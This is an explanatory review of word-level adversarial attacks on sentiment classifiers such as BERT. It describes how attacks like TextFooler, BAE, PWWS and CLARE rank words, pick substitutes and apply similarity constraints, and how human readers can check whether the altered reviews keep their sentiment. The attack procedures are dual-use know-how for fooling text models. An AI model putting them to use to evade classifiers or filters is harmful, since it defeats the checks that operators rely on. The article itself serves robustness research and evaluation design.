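# Whether word-level adversarial changes to a review preserve its sentiment, and how human readers judge them

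## What an altered review must keep to count as an adversarial example

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative, usually with a confidence score. Researchers train these programs on thousands of labelled reviews and test them on reviews that were not in the training set. A classifier that does well on the test may still be wrong when the same opinion is worded a little differently. One way to check is a word-level attack, which replaces individual words in a review until the classifier changes its prediction. The resulting text, called a perturbed review, counts as an adversarial example (an input built to make a model fail) only if the new prediction is wrong.

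A classifier can change its prediction after an attack and still be right. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, gives the example of a four-word review, "the acting is amateurish", which the classifier labelled negative with 63.7% confidence. An attack named IGA replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the classifier labelled the new sentence positive with 62.3% confidence. The attack succeeded by the usual measure, a changed prediction, but most people would agree with the new label because the sentence now praises the acting.

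*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an attack on the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Changing "film" to "films" flipped the classifier's prediction. The advice to stay away is the same in both versions, so the classifier was wrong about at least one of them.

### Three labels for one review

Keeping three labels separate helps to tell these two cases apart. The original label is the unaltered review's sentiment label in the dataset. The prediction is the classifier's label for a text, whether original or altered. The reader label is the sentiment human readers assign to a text, combined over several readers because individuals disagree.

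An attack normally starts from a review that the classifier labels the same way as the dataset; Asthana and colleagues, for instance, attacked only such reviews. Suppose readers agree with that label too. After the attack, the classifier and the readers can each keep their answer or change it, which gives four outcomes. The table shows them for "the acting is amateurish". Only the substitute "enthusiastic" is a real result; the other three are invented.

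| | Readers still see a negative review | Readers now see a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier still predicts negative** | "the acting is clumsy": the classifier is right and the attack has failed | "the acting is accomplished": the classifier has missed a real change of sentiment |
| **Classifier now predicts positive** | "the acting is unpolished": the classifier has made an error and the attack has exposed it | "the acting is enthusiastic": the classifier is right, about a different review |

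The attack success rate is the share of attacked reviews on which the classifier's prediction changed, so it counts both bottom cells, regardless of how readers judge the reviews. Only the bottom left cell, where readers keep their original answer, is evidence against the classifier. The share of attacked reviews in that cell is the valid success rate. If readers change their answer along with the classifier, the attack has produced a new review with the opposite opinion.

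The top right cell, where the classifier still outputs "negative" although the text has become positive, gets less attention. A researcher who scores that output against the original label will count it as correct. An evaluation that doesn't check the altered text's sentiment can therefore err in both directions, but papers highlight the attack success rate, which the bottom right cell can only inflate.

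### The inherited label

Much of the research on attacks leaves the reader out of the definition and lets each perturbed review inherit the label of the review it came from. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, put this assumption in formal terms. Let a review $x$ consist of the words $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and have the label $y$. For each position $i$ there is a set $S(x,i)$ of words that may stand there, including the original word. The set of all permitted perturbations is then

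$$B_{\text{perturb}}(x,y) = \{(\tilde{x}, y) : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for all } i\}.$$

The text changes from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ while $y$ stays as it was, so every perturbed review has the original label by definition.

Jia and colleagues had some grounds for this assumption. Their sample substitutions are mild ("best" to "better", "films" to "movies"), and they built their word sets on earlier work by Alzantot and colleagues, in which human judges had found that the perturbed texts kept their label. But the assumption has to cover an enormous number of texts, since the median full-length film review from IMDb has $10^{31}$ permitted versions. Nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of them, and an attack picks a version that changes the prediction rather than one at random.

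TextFooler, a widely used word-level attack, has the same gap between aim and formula. Its creators, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, list three requirements beyond fooling the classifier: people should still classify the text as before, it should mean the same, and it should read fluently. Their formal definition of a valid adversarial example has just two conditions,

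$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is an automatic similarity score and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score allowed. During the search, the similarity score stands in for the reader. Jin and colleagues did ask human judges afterwards, on a sample of the results. Others simply assert the point: an appendix to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduces an attack on a film review as a few word replacements "maintaining the original meaning of the text".

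The habit of assuming that a small change preserves the label comes from research on images, where it is much safer. In the classic example, adding invisible noise to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, use this example to explain what changes when the input is text. They require an adversarial text to fool the classifier, resemble the original, be fluent, and keep its original label. An altered image that resembles the original automatically meets the last requirement, because a picture that looks just like the panda is still a picture of a panda.

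The smallest possible change in a word-level attack replaces one whole word with another. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* that a reader can always see such a change. It may be harmless, but a single word can also determine the review's whole verdict. Xu and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "tolerable", which leaves the rest of the sentence intact but may reverse its sentiment. Some readers would probably hear faint approval in "tolerable", which is a reason to ask them. Xu and colleagues add that without the fourth requirement the task would be trivial, since an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" and claim success.

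Morris and colleagues describe preserving a text's meaning as the usual way for an attack to preserve its correct label. This is sensible for sentiment, because two reviews with the same meaning should nearly always get the same label. They note exceptions in other tasks, such as classifying text as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. For reviews, the main difficulty is practical, because an attack cannot measure directly whether the meaning survived. It has to estimate this with a constraint, an automatic rule such as a minimum similarity score.

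### Label, meaning and naturalness

Label preservation means that readers give the perturbed review the original label. Meaning preservation means that readers agree the perturbed review means the same as the original. Naturalness is how much a text reads as if a person wrote it. Researchers measure it with ratings or by asking readers whether they suspect the text was altered. The names vary between papers. Jin and colleagues call label preservation "human prediction consistency", and Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) call it "validity" in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*

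A word change can affect a review's sentiment, meaning and naturalness differently, as a few invented examples show. Changing "The plot is dull" to "The soundtrack is dull" keeps the negative sentiment and the ordinary English, but the complaint is now about a different fault. "My progeny loved this movie" has the same meaning and sentiment as "My kids loved this movie", though readers may find the wording unnatural. Changing "The ending is thoughtful" to "The ending is thoughtless" reverses the meaning and sentiment, but the new sentence reads naturally, so a test of naturalness alone would accept it.

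The remaining combination, in which the meaning stays the same but the label changes, is the rarest. It requires a word whose attitude can be separated from its content. "This cheap thriller took a week to shoot" and "This inexpensive thriller took a week to shoot" report the same fact, and many readers would agree that they say the same thing. But when asked about the sentiment, some would hear contempt in "cheap" and none in "inexpensive". Preserving meaning is therefore usually, but not always, a stricter demand than preserving the label. Asthana and colleagues, who asked their readers only about the label, call preserving it a narrow aspect of preserving the meaning.

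A long review can keep its sentiment label even when one of its statements is completely reversed. Mozes and colleagues show a review that calls a film one of the "dullest" its writer has seen. TextFooler changed the word to "neatest", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. Readers of the full text gave it an average sentiment of 1.0 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5, and a naturalness of 4.0 out of 5. The altered clause is praise on its own, but the rest of the review evidently outweighed it. This is a single review with only a handful of raters, but it is a clear example of a change that preserves the label, and so counts as a valid adversarial example, without preserving the meaning.

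Methods can also rank differently on sentiment preservation than on similarity and fluency. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), crowdworkers judged 50 successful adversarial texts from each of three methods. TextFooler's texts were the most natural and the most similar to their originals, but the paper's own method kept the original sentiment best. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) used separate tasks for meaning, sentiment and fluency with its 60 volunteers.

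How much a text's meaning can change before its label does depends on the task. Sentiment has two values, so a review can lose much of its content and keep its label. A factual claim can change less, since a different year or name may be enough to make it false. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), an attack did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of the sampled texts, which all came from a fact-checking dataset, kept their original meaning. They judged 63% to be changed in meaning and 30% to be nonsensical. These results are a strong reason for caution about automatic measures, but they don't show how often perturbed reviews keep their sentiment, because the judges rated meaning and the texts were not reviews.

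Whether a text must also be natural depends on what the attack is for. An awkward review can expose a classifier's error as well as a fluent one, if readers still see the original sentiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider texts that must get past a filter and then persuade a person, such as fake news or phishing emails, where odd wording defeats the purpose. Morris and colleagues mention an opposite case, the illegal distribution of documents, where recipients know that someone has altered the file and do not care.

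### The review collections

Most of the human studies draw on the same few datasets, which researchers still use. For example, *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack that needs few queries to the classifier, reports sentiment judgements by ten volunteers on perturbed texts from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDb. The datasets differ in text length and, less obviously, in the source of the original labels.

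| Collection | What one item is | Where the original label comes from | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (also called MR) | a snippet of a film review, usually one sentence | the verdict on the full review | 20–22 |
| SST-2 | a sentence or phrase from a film review | people who read that text | 19 |
| IMDb | a full film review | the reviewer's own rating | 215–231 |
| Yelp | a full review of a business | the reviewer's own stars | 152 |

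Jin and colleagues, Asthana and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues report these lengths for their versions of the data. Xu and colleagues also made Yelp sets with shorter reviews, averaging 34 and 82 words, by leaving out long ones.

Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, created the Rotten Tomatoes set from 10,662 snippets and gave each the label of its source review. They observe that a reviewer can list many good points before naming a fatal flaw. A snippet from the first half of such a review would be labeled "negative" but read as praise, even before any attack.

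SST-2 derives from the same data but has better-founded labels. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) explains that the Stanford Sentiment Treebank relabelled the Rotten Tomatoes sentences on a finer scale, and that SST-2 reduces this scale to two classes and drops the neutral items. *SentiWords* (2015) reports that three human judges rated each phrase, which makes the original label itself a sort of reader label. The organisers of the shared task described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017) made a two-way version by counting scores below 0.4 as negative and above 0.6 as positive and removing the sentences in between.

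IMDb contains 50,000 reviews, which Asthana and colleagues describe as highly polar, so the unaltered texts should be easy to judge. The Yelp set, from Zhang, Zhao and LeCun's *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), is far larger, with 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews. Zhang and colleagues write that one and two stars count as negative and three and four as positive, but Jin and colleagues describe the positive class as four and five stars. The difference could matter for a test with readers, since a three-star review is more likely to sound mixed.

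A reader can therefore disagree with a review's dataset label even when no one has altered the review. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants gave unaltered texts from Rotten Tomatoes, IMDb and Yelp the dataset's label 88.78% of the time.

Replacing one word can change a short review more than a long one. A single word is a twentieth of an average Rotten Tomatoes snippet and less than half a percent of an average IMDb review. But attacks can replace more than one word. When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, a pretrained language model they had trained further as a classifier, it replaced on average 16.7% of the words in Rotten Tomatoes snippets, 13.9% in Yelp reviews and 6.1% in IMDb reviews. At the average lengths, that is roughly three words in a snippet, 21 in a Yelp review and 13 in an IMDb review. The longer texts lose more words but still have far more left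 from which a reader can recover the verdict.

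## How attacks choose substitute words and where sentiment is lost

A word-level attack must choose which words in a review to replace and what to replace them with. Most attacks do this with the same loop, which *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes in general form. Attacks differ mainly in where they get substitutes and how strictly they filter them, and both choices affect how often the attack changes the review's sentiment.

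### The search loop

The attacker in this setting cannot look inside the classifier but can submit any text and get back a label and a confidence score. TextFooler first uses this access to rank the review's words. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence in the original label falls. For a review $X$ with label $Y$, the importance of the word $w_i$ is

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}),$$

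where $F_Y$ is the confidence in label $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the review without that word. If the deletion alone changes the prediction, Jin and colleagues add the amount by which confidence in the other label rose. TextFooler then removes very common words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking and starts with the most important word left:

1. It lists candidate substitutes for the word.
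2. It discards candidates that fail a constraint, for instance because they are a different part of speech or make the text score as too dissimilar.
3. It submits the review to the classifier once with each remaining candidate.
4. If any candidate changes the prediction, it keeps the one whose text scores as most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

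The attack fails if it runs out of words first.

In an invented example, a classifier is 96% confident that "The food was good" is positive. Deleting "food" lowers this to 95% and deleting "good" lowers it to 60%, so the attack tries to replace "good" first. The candidate substitutes are "great" (98% confidence in "positive"), "fresh" (94%), "cold" (35%) and "bad" (2%). Only "cold" and "bad" change the prediction, and the attack reports a success with whichever scores as more similar to the original. Both words turn the sentence into a complaint. The attack would have exposed an error only if "great" or "fresh" had changed the prediction.

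The ranking step already puts the sentiment at risk, because the words that most affect a sentiment classifier are often the ones that express the reviewer's opinion. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, describe their targets as the keywords that help the model reach its judgement. A poor substitute for "good" will probably alter the review's sentiment, while one for "food" might not.

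Attacks differ in how they search for substitutions. BERT-Attack ranks words by replacing each with a blank instead of deleting it, and changes only a fixed percentage of the top-ranked words. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Genetic attack, which keeps a set of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and recombines the most promising ones. Morris and colleagues compared this genetic search with TextFooler's search on Rotten Tomatoes, using TextFooler's candidates and constraints for both. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews, only a few points more than TextFooler's 91.1%, but needed about 3,200 queries to the classifier per review instead of 77.

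### Where the candidates come from

TextFooler and the Genetic attack find substitutes by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words occur. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, even when they express opposite sentiments, as "good" and "bad" do. Both attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. TextFooler takes the 50 nearest words as candidates, and the Genetic attack takes the nearest eight. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) proposes an attack that still uses word vectors, drawing its replacements from GloVe, the set from which the counter-fitted vectors derive.

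Counter-fitting deals with direct opposites, but a word can be near another without being its synonym. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler altered the snippet "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" by changing "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike". The classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative. Few readers would take "baffling and surprisingly sappy" as praise, so the new prediction is probably right. An antonym filter would not have caught this change, because "baffling" is not the opposite of "riveting".

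Each word also has only one vector, even if it has several senses. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", in which a synonym search that ignores context may replace "poor" with "broke". The new sentence no longer complains about the service, though it is closer to nonsense than to praise.

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms by sense. PWWS pools the synonyms of all a word's senses without checking which sense the sentence uses. Chiang and Lee illustrate the problem with "I highly recommend it". "Recommend" has the synonym "commend" when it means expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" when it means pushing for something. PWWS may use any of the three.

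*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) gives two examples of PWWS substitutions on SST-2. In a review that begins "A refreshing Korean film about five female high school friends", PWWS changed "A" to "axerophthol", a name for vitamin A, and "refreshing" to "review". The classifier's prediction went from 99% positive to 73% negative. The new sentence loses its one word of praise but doesn't condemn the film, so a reader who has to choose a label has little to go on except the friends' "uphill battle". The other review praises "the ultimate road-trip" with plenty of Pabst Blue Ribbon beer. PWWS changed "Blue" to "disconsolate", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. The praise is still there, so most readers would probably keep the original label.

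In linguistics, a sememe is a smallest unit of meaning. HowNet, a hand-built resource, labels each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with sememes from a set of about 2,000. The PSO attack, from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), uses these labels to find substitute words and is named after its search method, particle swarm optimisation.

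Labeling each sense of a word separately does not help if the attack uses the wrong sense. In You and Lowd's PSO example, a reviewer calls a film "a waste of" Robert De Niro and "the other good actors". PSO changed "waste" to "moor", presumably because both can mean barren land, and the classifier's prediction went from 98% negative to 93% positive. The substitution removes the main complaint but leaves the mention of "good actors". The reviewer also says that the film sticks to formula, though, so readers could judge the changed review as either positive or negative.

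BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE get candidate words from a masked language model, which is trained to predict missing words. BAE masks a word and takes the model's top 50 predictions. These tend to fit the grammar and context, which the other sources of candidates don't take into account. But a word can fit the gap and still contradict the original word. Garg and Ramakrishnan, who created BAE, note that the model may predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". Checking the part of speech doesn't help, because both words are adjectives, so BAE relies on a sentence similarity score to remove such candidates.

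The score does not always remove them. You and Lowd show an SST-2 review which says that a director's guidelines for his actors were cleverer and better written than the finished film, and calls this "a bad sign". BAE changed "bad" to "good", and the classifier's prediction went from 97% negative to 95% positive. You and Lowd rightly call the substitute a complete antonym. The reader label may not change, however, because the unflattering comparison is still in the text and some readers may take the new ending as irony.

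BERT-Attack leaves the word in place and takes substitutes from BERT's predictions for that position. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that this keeps the candidates closer to the original than masking the word would. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", the sentence gives no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". But they also write that the model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they filter out antonyms with a dictionary. This filter would block replacing "good" with "bad", but not with "cold".

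CLARE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, can also insert a word or merge two neighbouring words into one, so it goes beyond replacement. An insertion can turn "I recommend" into "I highly recommend", and a merger can turn "New York" into "York". Either operation could reverse a verdict, for example by merging "not good" into "good" (an invented case). From the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of candidates that pass its constraints, CLARE chooses

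$$z = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \; p_f(y \mid \tilde{x}_{z'}),$$

the word that leaves the classifier with the least confidence in the original label $y$. If the classifier is any good, its confidence in "positive" roughly follows how positive the text is. The formula then amounts to a search for the word that makes a positive review least positive, and only the constraints hold it back.

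### How many substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee measured how often such attacks use real synonyms. They took successful attacks from a public collection and used software to predict the sense of each replaced word in its sentence. Using WordNet, they then classified each substitute as a right-sense synonym, a wrong-sense synonym, an antonym, another form of the same word (such as a different tense), or none of these. Every row of the table covers attacks on a BERT classifier.

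| Attack and texts | Right-sense synonym | Wrong-sense synonym | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, news | 16–20% | 73–75% | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| BAE, news | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
| TextFooler, SST-2 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 90.1% |
| TextFooler, IMDb | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.02% | 6.6% | 88.3% |

The PWWS figures are ranges because the paper gives two sets of percentages for the same 26,600 replaced words: 20.2% and 75.4% in the main text, and 16.2% and 73.2% in an appendix. In both sets, about three quarters of the substitutes belong to the wrong sense of the word they replace.

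The candidate lists look similar before any constraint applies. Chiang and Lee drew 30 candidates per word from each of three sources, again on news texts. Counter-fitted vectors supplied an average of 0.22 right-sense synonyms, 1.01 wrong-sense synonyms and no antonyms. BERT supplied 0.08 right-sense synonyms and 0.06 antonyms when the word was hidden, and 0.14 right-sense synonyms and 0.09 antonyms when it was visible. Either way, BERT proposed more than half as many antonyms as right-sense synonyms. (Chiang and Lee assign the hidden-word method to BERT-Attack and the visible-word method to BAE, the reverse of what the papers on those attacks describe.) At least 27 of the 30 candidates from each source were neither synonyms nor antonyms.

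These figures are about synonyms and are only a loose guide to sentiment. The last column of the table mixes harmless and harmful changes. Replacing "poor" with "terrible" makes a complaint harsher but leaves it a complaint, whether or not WordNet lists the two as synonyms. Replacing "riveting" with "baffling" would count in the same column, but it would spoil a compliment. The low antonym rates are therefore weak evidence that sentiment survives, since a substitute can change the sentiment without being an antonym of the original word. In addition, the rates for BAE come from news articles, where the classifier has to recognise a topic, so swapping "good" and "bad" would do little to help the attack.

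The comparison between attacks is not quite fair either. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, so most of them count as synonyms of some kind, while a suitable word from another source counts as a miss if WordNet doesn't list it. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that no human judges looked at the unclassified words, but argue that a valid substitute must at least be a WordNet synonym. That requirement is reasonable if the aim is to preserve meaning, but too strict if the aim is only to preserve the sentiment label.

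### Constraints and their default thresholds

With candidate lists like these, the constraints matter a lot. Most of them use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and gives 1 if they are the same. In a counter-fitted space, perfect synonyms should score 1 and perfect antonyms 0. To compare whole sentences, the attacks mostly use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a text into a single vector. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the default settings of four attacks.

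| Attack | Candidates per word | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none |
| BERT-Attack | 48 from a masked language model | none | 0.2 |
| BAE | 50 from a masked language model | none | 0.936 |

BERT-Attack may change at most 40% of a text's words. Chiang and Lee list a minimum sentence similarity of 0.7 for CLARE. For the Genetic attack, they list a language-model check on the grammar and a maximum distance of 0.5 between word vectors.

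The same attack can be more or less strict in different studies. Jin and colleagues set TextFooler's word threshold to 0.7, and Garg and Ramakrishnan set BAE's sentence threshold to 0.8. Hauser and colleagues list 0.5 and 0.936 for these thresholds. They ran the attacks in TextAttack, a software library that many later studies also use. Comparing two studies of TextFooler therefore requires checking which settings each one used. Researchers also choose settings partly with the attack's success rate in mind. Li, Zhang and colleagues say that stricter thresholds give more fluent and more similar texts but can lower the success rate, and that they set theirs as a compromise.

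Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from antonyms and from wrong-sense synonyms, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Requiring a minimum word similarity should therefore stop an attack from replacing "good" with "bad", but would often let it replace "recommend" with "urge". BAE and BERT-Attack have no such minimum by default, although their candidates are the most likely to include antonyms.

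Sentence similarity is a poor check on word substitutions. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text and measured how similar the result was to the original. Texts with antonyms scored about the same as texts with synonyms, and even randomly chosen common words mostly left the score above 0.8. The score depends heavily on the words two texts share, and they still share most of their words after a few replacements. BERT-Attack's similarity threshold of 0.2 can therefore exclude very few substitutions.

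Hauser and colleagues found a further weakness in TextFooler. It compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so many small changes can take the text far from where it began. On Yelp, TextFooler changed the prediction for 90.47% of reviews with its normal sentence check and 91.40% without it, so the check made almost no difference. When Hauser and colleagues kept the same threshold but compared each new version with the original, the rate fell to 49.22%.

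Morris and colleagues also tested the effect of removing each constraint from a stricter version of TextFooler, which succeeded on 10.6% of Rotten Tomatoes snippets with all constraints in place. The success rate rose to 52.9% without the word-similarity constraint, 28.7% without the sentence constraint, and 11.6% without the grammar check.

### How selection concentrates sentiment changes

Even if the constraints work fairly well and only a few candidates in a hundred change the sentiment, the proportion among successful attacks will be higher. An attack keeps the candidates that change the prediction, and a classifier that works should change its prediction when the sentiment changes.

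The following numbers are invented. Of 10,000 candidates, 5% change the sentiment for readers, and the classifier flips on 90% of these. The other 95% are harmless, but the classifier wrongly flips on 5% of them. The last column of the table shows a better classifier, which wrongly flips on only 1% of the harmless candidates.

| | Candidates | Predictions changed | Predictions changed, better classifier |
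|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment changes for readers | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Sentiment stays the same | 9,500 | 475 | 95 |
| Real sentiment changes among the successes | | 49% | 83% |

About half of the successes against the ordinary classifier are real changes of sentiment, though only one candidate in twenty was. Against the better classifier the share is five in six. In general, if a share $c$ of the candidates changes the sentiment, and the classifier flips on a share $f$ of these and on a share $e$ of the harmless ones, the share of successes that are real sentiment changes is

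$$\frac{c f}{c f + (1-c)\,e}.$$

As $e$ falls, the result approaches 1. The fewer real errors a classifier makes, the less we can learn about it from a successful attack. To limit the share to 10% with the same $f$, the constraints would need to reduce $c$ to about 0.6% for the ordinary classifier and 0.12% for the better one.

The calculation assumes that each trial replaces one word with one candidate, drawn at random from those that passed the constraints. It also assumes that readers agree on whether the sentiment changed, that the rates are the same for every review, and that every changed prediction counts equally as a success.

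Real attacks try many candidate words, which gives them many chances to change the sentiment. Suppose a word has 50 candidates, and each independently has a 5% chance of changing the sentiment and, if it does, a 90% chance of changing the prediction too. Each candidate then has a 4.5% chance of changing both, and the chance that at least one does is 90%. An attack could therefore report a 90% success rate by replacing one word per review, even if the classifier never erred on a candidate that preserved the sentiment. Attacks that replace several words can also weaken the sentiment gradually, without any single replacement that readers would blame.

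TextFooler and BAE instead choose the most similar of the successful candidates, which favours harmless changes if the similarity score can recognise them. Chiang and Lee's results on antonyms suggest that sentence similarity scores often fail to do this. Attacks that choose the candidate with the lowest confidence, such as CLARE, probably favour real sentiment changes even more than the calculation suggests.

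Hauser and colleagues compared how often the original and substitute words appeared in Yelp training reviews of each class. Depending on the attack, 73–76% of the original words were relatively more frequent in reviews with the same label as the attacked review, but only 34–45% of the substitutes were. The attacks thus tended to replace words typical of the review's own class with words typical of the opposite class, as one would expect if many substitutes changed the sentiment.

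The same counts are also consistent with real classifier errors. A word can be more common in negative reviews without expressing anything negative, and a classifier that relies on it is making a mistake. Many substitutes were also very rare, so the classifier may have failed on some of them because it had hardly seen them. The median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 4,240 times in the training reviews, and the median substitute occurred 19 times. Readers' answers, unlike word counts, can show which explanation holds for a given review.

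## How to ask readers for the sentiment and score their answers

Checking an attack with readers means comparing the match rates for perturbed and unaltered reviews. The match rate is the share of texts whose reader label equals the original label. Readers disagree with some original labels even on unaltered reviews, so the rate for perturbed reviews means little without this baseline. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of reviews differ only in the replaced words and are judged by comparable groups of readers.

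### Choosing the texts

The perturbed reviews should be a random sample of the attack's successes, so that the results can show how many of those successes are real classifier errors. The sample can still be balanced. For each attack, Xu and colleagues randomly drew 25 successes that went from positive to negative and 25 that went the other way. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced theirs by attack and by the share of words replaced. Balancing by the share of words replaced makes it easier to compare light and heavy alteration, but the sample may then contain more heavily altered reviews than the attack usually produces, and the overall match rate applies only to that balanced sample.

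A study of several attacks should start them all from the same reviews, as *LBA* does with 50 originals per dataset and five attacks. Otherwise one attack may look better because it was given clearer reviews. But *LBA* gives no human match rate for the originals, so we can't tell how much of each attack's shortfall in match rate existed before any word changed.

The unaltered reviews should come from the same pool as the perturbed ones. Attacks start from reviews that the classifier labelled correctly, and these are probably clearer than average. A baseline from the whole dataset would then be too low and would hide some of the damage. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) avoided this in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* by giving readers 100 perturbed reviews and their originals.

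The same readers should also judge both kinds of text, in random order. Xu and colleagues collected their baseline in a separate survey, so part of any difference could come from who answered each survey.

### Showing them to readers

Readers should see only the perturbed review when they are asked for its sentiment. If they also see the original, they can easily overlook a word like "baffling" because they know the reviewer wrote "riveting". Xu and colleagues showed the two versions side by side only when they asked whether one was a good paraphrase of the other.

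Someone who read the original ten minutes earlier has the same advantage, so no reader should get both versions of a review. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each participant five perturbed and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and made sure none of the unaltered texts was the source of a perturbed one. Meng and Wattenhofer shuffled their texts but mention no such rule. A simple way to follow the rule and still use each original as the baseline for its perturbed version is to make two lists and give each reader one. The first has the perturbed versions of half the reviews and the originals of the other half, and the second has the reverse.

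What readers know about the test also matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues told readers at the start that a program had replaced words in some of the texts, because they wanted to ask about suspicion as well as sentiment. Readers who expect tampering may try to work out what the original said instead of judging the text as written. Mozes and colleagues used separate groups of readers for sentiment and naturalness, which is safer.

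Online readers are often in a hurry, so most studies screen for attention. Xu and colleagues started with a quiz of ten control questions and admitted only readers who got at least 80% right. They then hid one more control question on each page of ten. Someone guessing between two answers would pass the quiz about 5% of the time. Control questions should be unaltered reviews with an obvious verdict. If they include perturbed reviews that the researchers have labelled themselves, the screening removes readers who disagree with the researchers about the sentiment of perturbed reviews, which is what the test is meant to measure. Because control questions are easy by design, they should not count towards the baseline.

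### How many readers per text

A single reader can misread a sentence or click the wrong button, so each text needs several readers. Meng and Wattenhofer used five per text, and Mozes and colleagues had 3.55 on average. If there are two possible answers and the target is three readers, the third is needed only when the first two disagree, because two matching answers are already a majority. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), a study of altered texts in reading comprehension, used a third annotator in this way. If each reader independently matches the original label 90% of the time, the first two will disagree on 18% of texts, so each text will need an average of 2.18 readers instead of three. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a longer version, which added two annotators after a disagreement and another two if there was still no clear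 majority.

More readers per text means fewer texts for the same money. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found in simulations on emotion labels that spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 budget settings, 14 of them significantly. A second extra label on the same item also helped much less than the first. The paper warns that this is not a universal rule, but the results suggest that asking 30 readers about each of ten reviews would be a poor use of 300 answers.

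Studies also differ in how they combine readers' answers. Meng and Wattenhofer took the majority label for each text, whereas *LBA* and Dyrmishi and colleagues scored individual answers. The two methods can give different results. Suppose each reader independently has a 70% chance of matching the original label on every text. Scoring individual answers gives 70%, but the majority of five readers matches on 84% of texts. If instead all readers agree, and 30% of the texts have really changed sentiment, both methods give 70%. A majority vote corrects for careless answers but not for reviews whose sentiment has changed. Anyone comparing two studies should therefore check which method each one used, and the baseline must be scored the same way as the perturbed texts.

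### Answer formats and ties

The simplest format is a forced choice between positive and negative, which Dyrmishi and colleagues used. Readers must label every text, even one that no longer makes sense, and a reader who guesses will match the original label about half the time.

Xu and colleagues added the answer "Cannot tell", which separates reviews that now express the opposite opinion from reviews that no longer express a clear one. But a reader may choose this answer because a review is balanced, contains no opinion, or is gibberish. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, gave annotators separate labels for "unsure" and "garbled". A test of perturbed reviews could do the same.

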